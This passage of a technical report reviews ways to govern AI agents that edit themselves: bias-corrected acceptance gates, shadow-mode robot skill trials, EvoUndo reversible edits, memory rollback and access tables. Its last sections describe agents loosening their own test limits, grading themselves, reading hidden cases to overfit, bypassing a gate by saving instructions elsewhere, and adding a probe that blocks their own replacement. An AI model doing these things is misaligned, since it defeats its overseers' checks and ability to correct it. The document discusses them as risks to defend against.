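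Agents with the system had higher average task scores in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the gains were statistically clear. In the larger of those two comparisons, which had 166 tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The agents without the system couldn't write lasting rules at all. Measuring how much the gate contributed would require a comparison with agents that kept every rule they wrote. The system raised total costs by 72%, and runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

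In one run, the agent began 0.017 ahead of the ordinary version and ended 0.016 behind, as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the gate or was still on trial. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. Another check replays all the stored failures with the active rules, but it reacts only when the score in some case falls by 0.05, so it could miss a small decline spread over many tasks.

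### When the scores are too generous

A gate also depends on accurate scores. During development of the self-healing system, the AI models that judged the agent's work wrongly penalized it for using the system's own diagnostic tools. The judges blamed those tools in about 14% of the sampled explanations, until new instructions reduced the share to 0.17%.

Errors in the agent's favor are more dangerous. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes measuring how much the usual evaluator overstates a new version's improvement, then subtracting that amount. The calculation needs two fresh sets of cases. The evaluator scores the old and new versions on n cases, which gives an average gain d. On m other cases, a more reliable procedure scores both versions too, which gives the evaluator's average overstatement w. The cautious estimate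 of the real gain is

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

where e is the permitted chance of error in each of the two measurements. The square roots allow for bad luck in the choice of cases. On the gateway, technicians' findings could serve as the more reliable procedure.

A new version passes only if L reaches a minimum worthwhile gain on at least one main goal and the tests rule out a drop of more than a set amount in any protected ability. It must also meet fixed requirements, such as limits on its permissions, regardless of its scores. It then needs a limited trial in real use, during which it may not edit itself.

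An agent that proposes many versions gets many chances to pass by luck. If each of 20 useless versions had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Lonkar therefore shrinks e, the allowed chance of error, in proportion to 1/j² for the jth version, so that the total chance of error stays below 5%. Sequential tests can similarly divide their allowed error among repeated looks at the data.

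### A simulation of good and harmful updates

Lonkar tested the rule on random numbers, without a real agent. Each simulated campaign had ten updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good update raised the true score by 0.25, a harmful one lowered it by 0.10, and the minimum worthwhile gain was 0.05. The naive rule used for comparison allowed for chance in the same way but didn't correct for the evaluator's bias.

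| Cases in each of the two sets | Evaluator's bias | Campaigns with a harmful update accepted, naive rule | The same, governed rule | Good updates accepted by the governed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 76.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 65.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 100% |

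A bias of 0.25 makes a harmful update with a true effect of −0.10 look like a gain of 0.15, which is above the minimum, so the naive rule accepts it. With a bias of 0.10, the same update looks like no change and the rule rejects it. In this simulation, the naive rule is therefore dangerous only if the bias exceeds about 0.15, and above that it fails almost completely. By chance, about three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful updates, so the naive rule probably accepted a harmful update in every campaign that had any.

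The governed rule's weakness is that it rejects good updates when it has too few cases. With 5,000 cases in each set and an unbiased evaluator, it accepted only 52.6% of good updates, while the naive rule accepted them all. This share, called the rule's power, varied between bias levels in a way that is hard to explain. The rule subtracts the bias back out, and by its formulas the power should be roughly two thirds at every level, so the simulation may differ from its description.

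The correction also fails if the cases used to measure the evaluator's bias don't represent the test cases. In another simulation, the bias was 0.25 on the test cases but 0.05 on the measurement cases. The governed rule then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 cases in each set. On the gateway, this could happen if technicians checked only the easy diagnoses.

The gateway couldn't collect enough cases anyway, because testing one main goal and one protected ability with 5,000 cases in each set takes 20,000 cases, or 11 years at five faults a day. The number is this high partly because the formula makes no assumption about how scores vary within their range. Lonkar notes that formulas using the observed variation can need fewer cases. An owner with thousands of gateways could also pool their diagnoses.

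### Comparing each version with a fixed one

For protected abilities, Lonkar's method compares every new version with the same fixed reference version, not with the one in use, and this part of the method is easy to copy. If each update is allowed to lower accuracy by up to two percentage points and the supervisor compares it only with the version before it, ten accepted updates could lower accuracy by 20 points. With a fixed reference, the total loss stays within two points, apart from errors in the tests.

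An owner who has to replace the reference can compare the new one with the old and add any permitted loss to the total. If the limit starts at two points, two replacements that each allow a one-point loss would raise it to four.

The last-known-good record can't serve as this reference, because it changes with every commit. The gateway needs a second record that names the reference version. The gateway should also keep that version's answers to the stored cases, so that it can compare later versions with the reference without rerunning it.

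### Running a new version without giving it control

Stored cases can't reproduce everything that happens in real use, so *Governed Capability Evolution* adds a shadow stage, a side-by-side trial like the one Wactorz gives new models. The paper tests this on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects.

A new skill for the arm goes through seven stages:

1. The system registers the new version without activating it.
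2. It checks whether other programs can still call the skill, whether the safety rules cover it, whether it behaves as expected, and whether the robot could recover if it failed.
3. It tests the skill in isolation, with added noise and delays.
4. It runs the skill in shadow mode.
5. It activates the skill if the results meet the requirements for that setting, which are stricter near people.
6. It monitors the skill in use.
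7. It restores the old version if necessary and records what happened.

The monitor counts warnings from the safety rules as well as tracking the success rate, anomalies and interventions. When a figure crosses its threshold, the system can restrict the skill or ask a person instead of rolling back. The paper doesn't give the threshold values, so another team would have to choose its own.

The experiment lasted six rounds of upgrades and compared this process with two others. One never upgraded the robot, and the other installed every new version immediately. These are the averages for the last round:

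| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Governed upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated upgrades that led to unsafe behavior | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a safety rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Governed upgrades kept only about a quarter of the improvement in completed tasks. The difference between governed and immediate upgrades was statistically clear for unsafe behavior (p = 0.003) but not for completed tasks (p = 0.094). The researchers planted the faults themselves, mostly to match the four checks in the second stage, so the process might catch fewer unanticipated faults.

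Isolated tests found 60% of the problems caught before activation, and shadow mode found the other 40%. One kind of problem, unstable retrying, appeared only in shadow mode. The gateway could easily use shadow mode, because its agent can diagnose a fault without acting on the result. Shadow mode would be less informative for a version that asks technicians questions, since nobody would answer them.

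In simulation, rollback worked in about 80% of attempts with added disturbances such as sensor noise and slow motors. A 20% failure rate is high for a simulator, which can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm could be harder to roll back because it might be holding an object or pressing against something.

Using recorded runs, the researchers also calculated that successful rollbacks would have fallen from 79.6% to 58.3% without the second stage's check on recovery. This suggests that checking in advance whether an upgrade can be undone matters, though they did not test it in a new experiment.

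### Testing the undo before accepting the edit

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that edit their own harnesses. A model proposed one edit for each of 600 tasks, and 122 of the edits didn't achieve their purpose. Of the 478 that did, 281 could be undone reliably and 197, about two in five, failed the recovery test.

An edit often erases the information needed to reverse it. If the agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings contain only the new value. EvoUndo therefore records the old value before the edit, and whether the setting existed. To undo the edit, it restores the old value, or deletes the setting if the edit created it.

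An undo can work on the harness where the agent wrote it and fail on another. For example, an undo that resets a setting to 30 seconds is wrong on a machine where the setting started at 45. EvoUndo tests each edit and its undo on many states of the harness, with different settings, tools and files. The undo must first work in all ten development states, whose results the model may see. It must then work in at least 19 of 20 similar hidden states and at least 19 of 20 that differ more in structure.

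The number 19 comes from a statistical lower limit. If a share p of n trials succeeds, EvoUndo requires

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) ≥ 0.85

The left side of the formula is 0.855 with 19 successes in 20 and 0.77 with 18. The formula is crude for such small samples, but the combined requirements are strict. If the states are independent, an undo that works in 90% of them has a 39% chance of passing one hidden set, a 15% chance of passing both, and a 5% chance of passing both and all ten development states. An undo that works in 99% of them has an 87% chance of passing everything.

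### Why a richer recovery language helped

Sah and colleagues then asked the model to repair the 197 failures. The model could not change the edit itself, only what the system recorded, how the system undid it, and the list of parts the edit affected. It had four attempts, with feedback after each failure. None of the four kinds of feedback led to any repairs, but starting again without feedback repaired six failures.

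The same approach had worked on 120 edits whose undo the researchers had deliberately damaged, where the best ordinary feedback led to 114 repairs. The main difference was the recovery language, the set of commands the model could use to write an undo. All 120 edits had a solution in that language, but a program the researchers wrote to construct solutions for the 197 natural failures found them for only 48.

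The original language could restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules for routing requests, but it couldn't restore a file, close a network connection, or put a program back in its old place in a sequence. For example, if an agent adds a filter at the front of the chain of programs that process each request, the system has to record the order of the chain and restore it to undo the change. A model that has no command for this can't undo the change, however much feedback it gets.

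A richer language added commands for files, connections, sequences and event handlers, and for undoing several changes in order. With it, the model repaired 180 of the 197 useful edits that had not been reversible, bringing the reversible total to 461 of 478.

Telling the model exactly which parts of the state were still wrong helped with a different group of failures. Of the 48 that the original language could handle, the model repaired 38, up from none. Adding this feedback to the richer language lowered total repairs from 180 to 167, but a smaller experiment with another model didn't show the same drop.

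Stricter testing again had a drawback. On 300 new tasks, testing each undo in 20 development states instead of two reduced wrongly accepted undos from 16.8% to none, but it lowered the share of tasks that ended with a reliable undo from 49.7% to 35.0%.

All of these harness states were simulated, and EvoUndo doesn't model outside services. An undo can't recall a message that has already been sent, so effects like this still need compensating actions.

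### Saving only what the edit touched

An agent may make other useful changes before anyone notices that an old edit was bad. Sah and colleagues tested this case by making a second, legitimate change and then undoing only the first. They compared EvoUndo with two kinds of snapshot.

| Method | Second change affects a different part | Second change affects the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
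| Snapshot of only what the first edit touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

A full snapshot always failed because restoring it erased the second change too. The limited snapshot did best, and EvoUndo never succeeded where the limited snapshot had failed. The gateway should therefore save the old contents of whatever an edit changes, and use a written undo only for things it can't restore by copying, such as an open connection. EvoUndo is meant for those cases, but the experiment doesn't show that it handles them better.

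The "same part" results also suggest a simple precaution. If the agent edits a list that an earlier edit changed, the supervisor can treat the two edits as one and undo them together.

### Restoring what the agent remembers

Reverting an agent to version 41's code may not restore its earlier judgment, because the agent also reads its saved notes. Suppose version 42 wrongly concludes that sensor 12 always gives false alarms and saves that as a fact in its notes. After the revert, version 41 reads the note and ignores sensor 12 too. In a real case of memory affecting behavior, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

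Restoring all the notes from before the trial would remove the mistake, but also everything useful the agent had learned since. The supervisor can instead label each note with the version that wrote it. After a revert, it hides the notes that version 42 wrote until the agent or a technician has checked them against the original readings. It also has to track copies, since version 41 might summarize a bad note before anyone finds it. Exo's protected history would help because it keeps earlier versions of the agent's saved files.

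The supervisor should then run 41 on the stored cases again. If 41 does worse than it did before the trial, something other than the code has changed. The supervisor should also list the diagnoses that 42 sent out, so that technicians can recheck any they haven't yet acted on.

### Why the agent can't grade itself

An agent can weaken its own tests without bad intentions. Suppose version 42 fails a probe that allows ten seconds for a diagnosis. The agent looks for the cause and raises the limit to 60 seconds. This might correct a bad probe or hide a real fault. The supervisor can't tell which, so a candidate version must pass the probes that existed before its trial began.

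Scores need the same protection. Lonkar warns that a self-confirming loop can arise when one agent proposes, evaluates and approves a change using overlapping evidence. A separate copy of the same model isn't fully independent either, because it may prefer the same style of answer or make the same mistakes. By contrast, the technician's finding that a sensor was sound doesn't depend on the model.

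The last-known-good record needs the strictest protection. If an agent wrote its own candidate version, say 42, to that record, it would commit the candidate, and any later revert would start version 42 again.

EvoUndo has the agent list the parts that an edit affects. The system compares the harness before and after the edit and rejects any edit with an unlisted effect. In a test with 300 deliberately incomplete lists, it caught every omission.

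The agent can also spoil a test by reading it. If it sees the stored cases that version 42 failed, it can write a version 43 that handles those cases and little else. In EvoUndo's main experiment, the model saw summary results from the hidden states after each failed attempt, which may have helped it slightly. The later test on 300 new tasks kept those results hidden.

The gateway's agent still needs to learn from its failures, so the supervisor can divide access like this:

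| Item | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Its own code, prompts and tools | Edit them to make a candidate |
| Practice cases | Read them and test itself on them |
| Hidden cases and their answers | Nothing |
| Scores and reasons for a rejection | Read a summary after the decision |
| Probes and the commit rule | Suggest changes for later trials |
| Last-known-good record and reference version | Read them |

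Each summary reveals a little about the hidden cases, so the supervisor should regularly move those cases to the practice set and replace them with new ones. File permissions have to enforce the table. The self-healing system keeps its evaluator, gate and stored cases out of the agent's reach, but it relies on the agent not trying to get around the gate, for example by saving instructions somewhere else.

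A probe that an agent suggests should have no effect on updates until the owner approves it. The controller postpones every update while the current version fails a probe, so an agent that added a probe no version can pass could block its own replacement, even by a version with a security fix.
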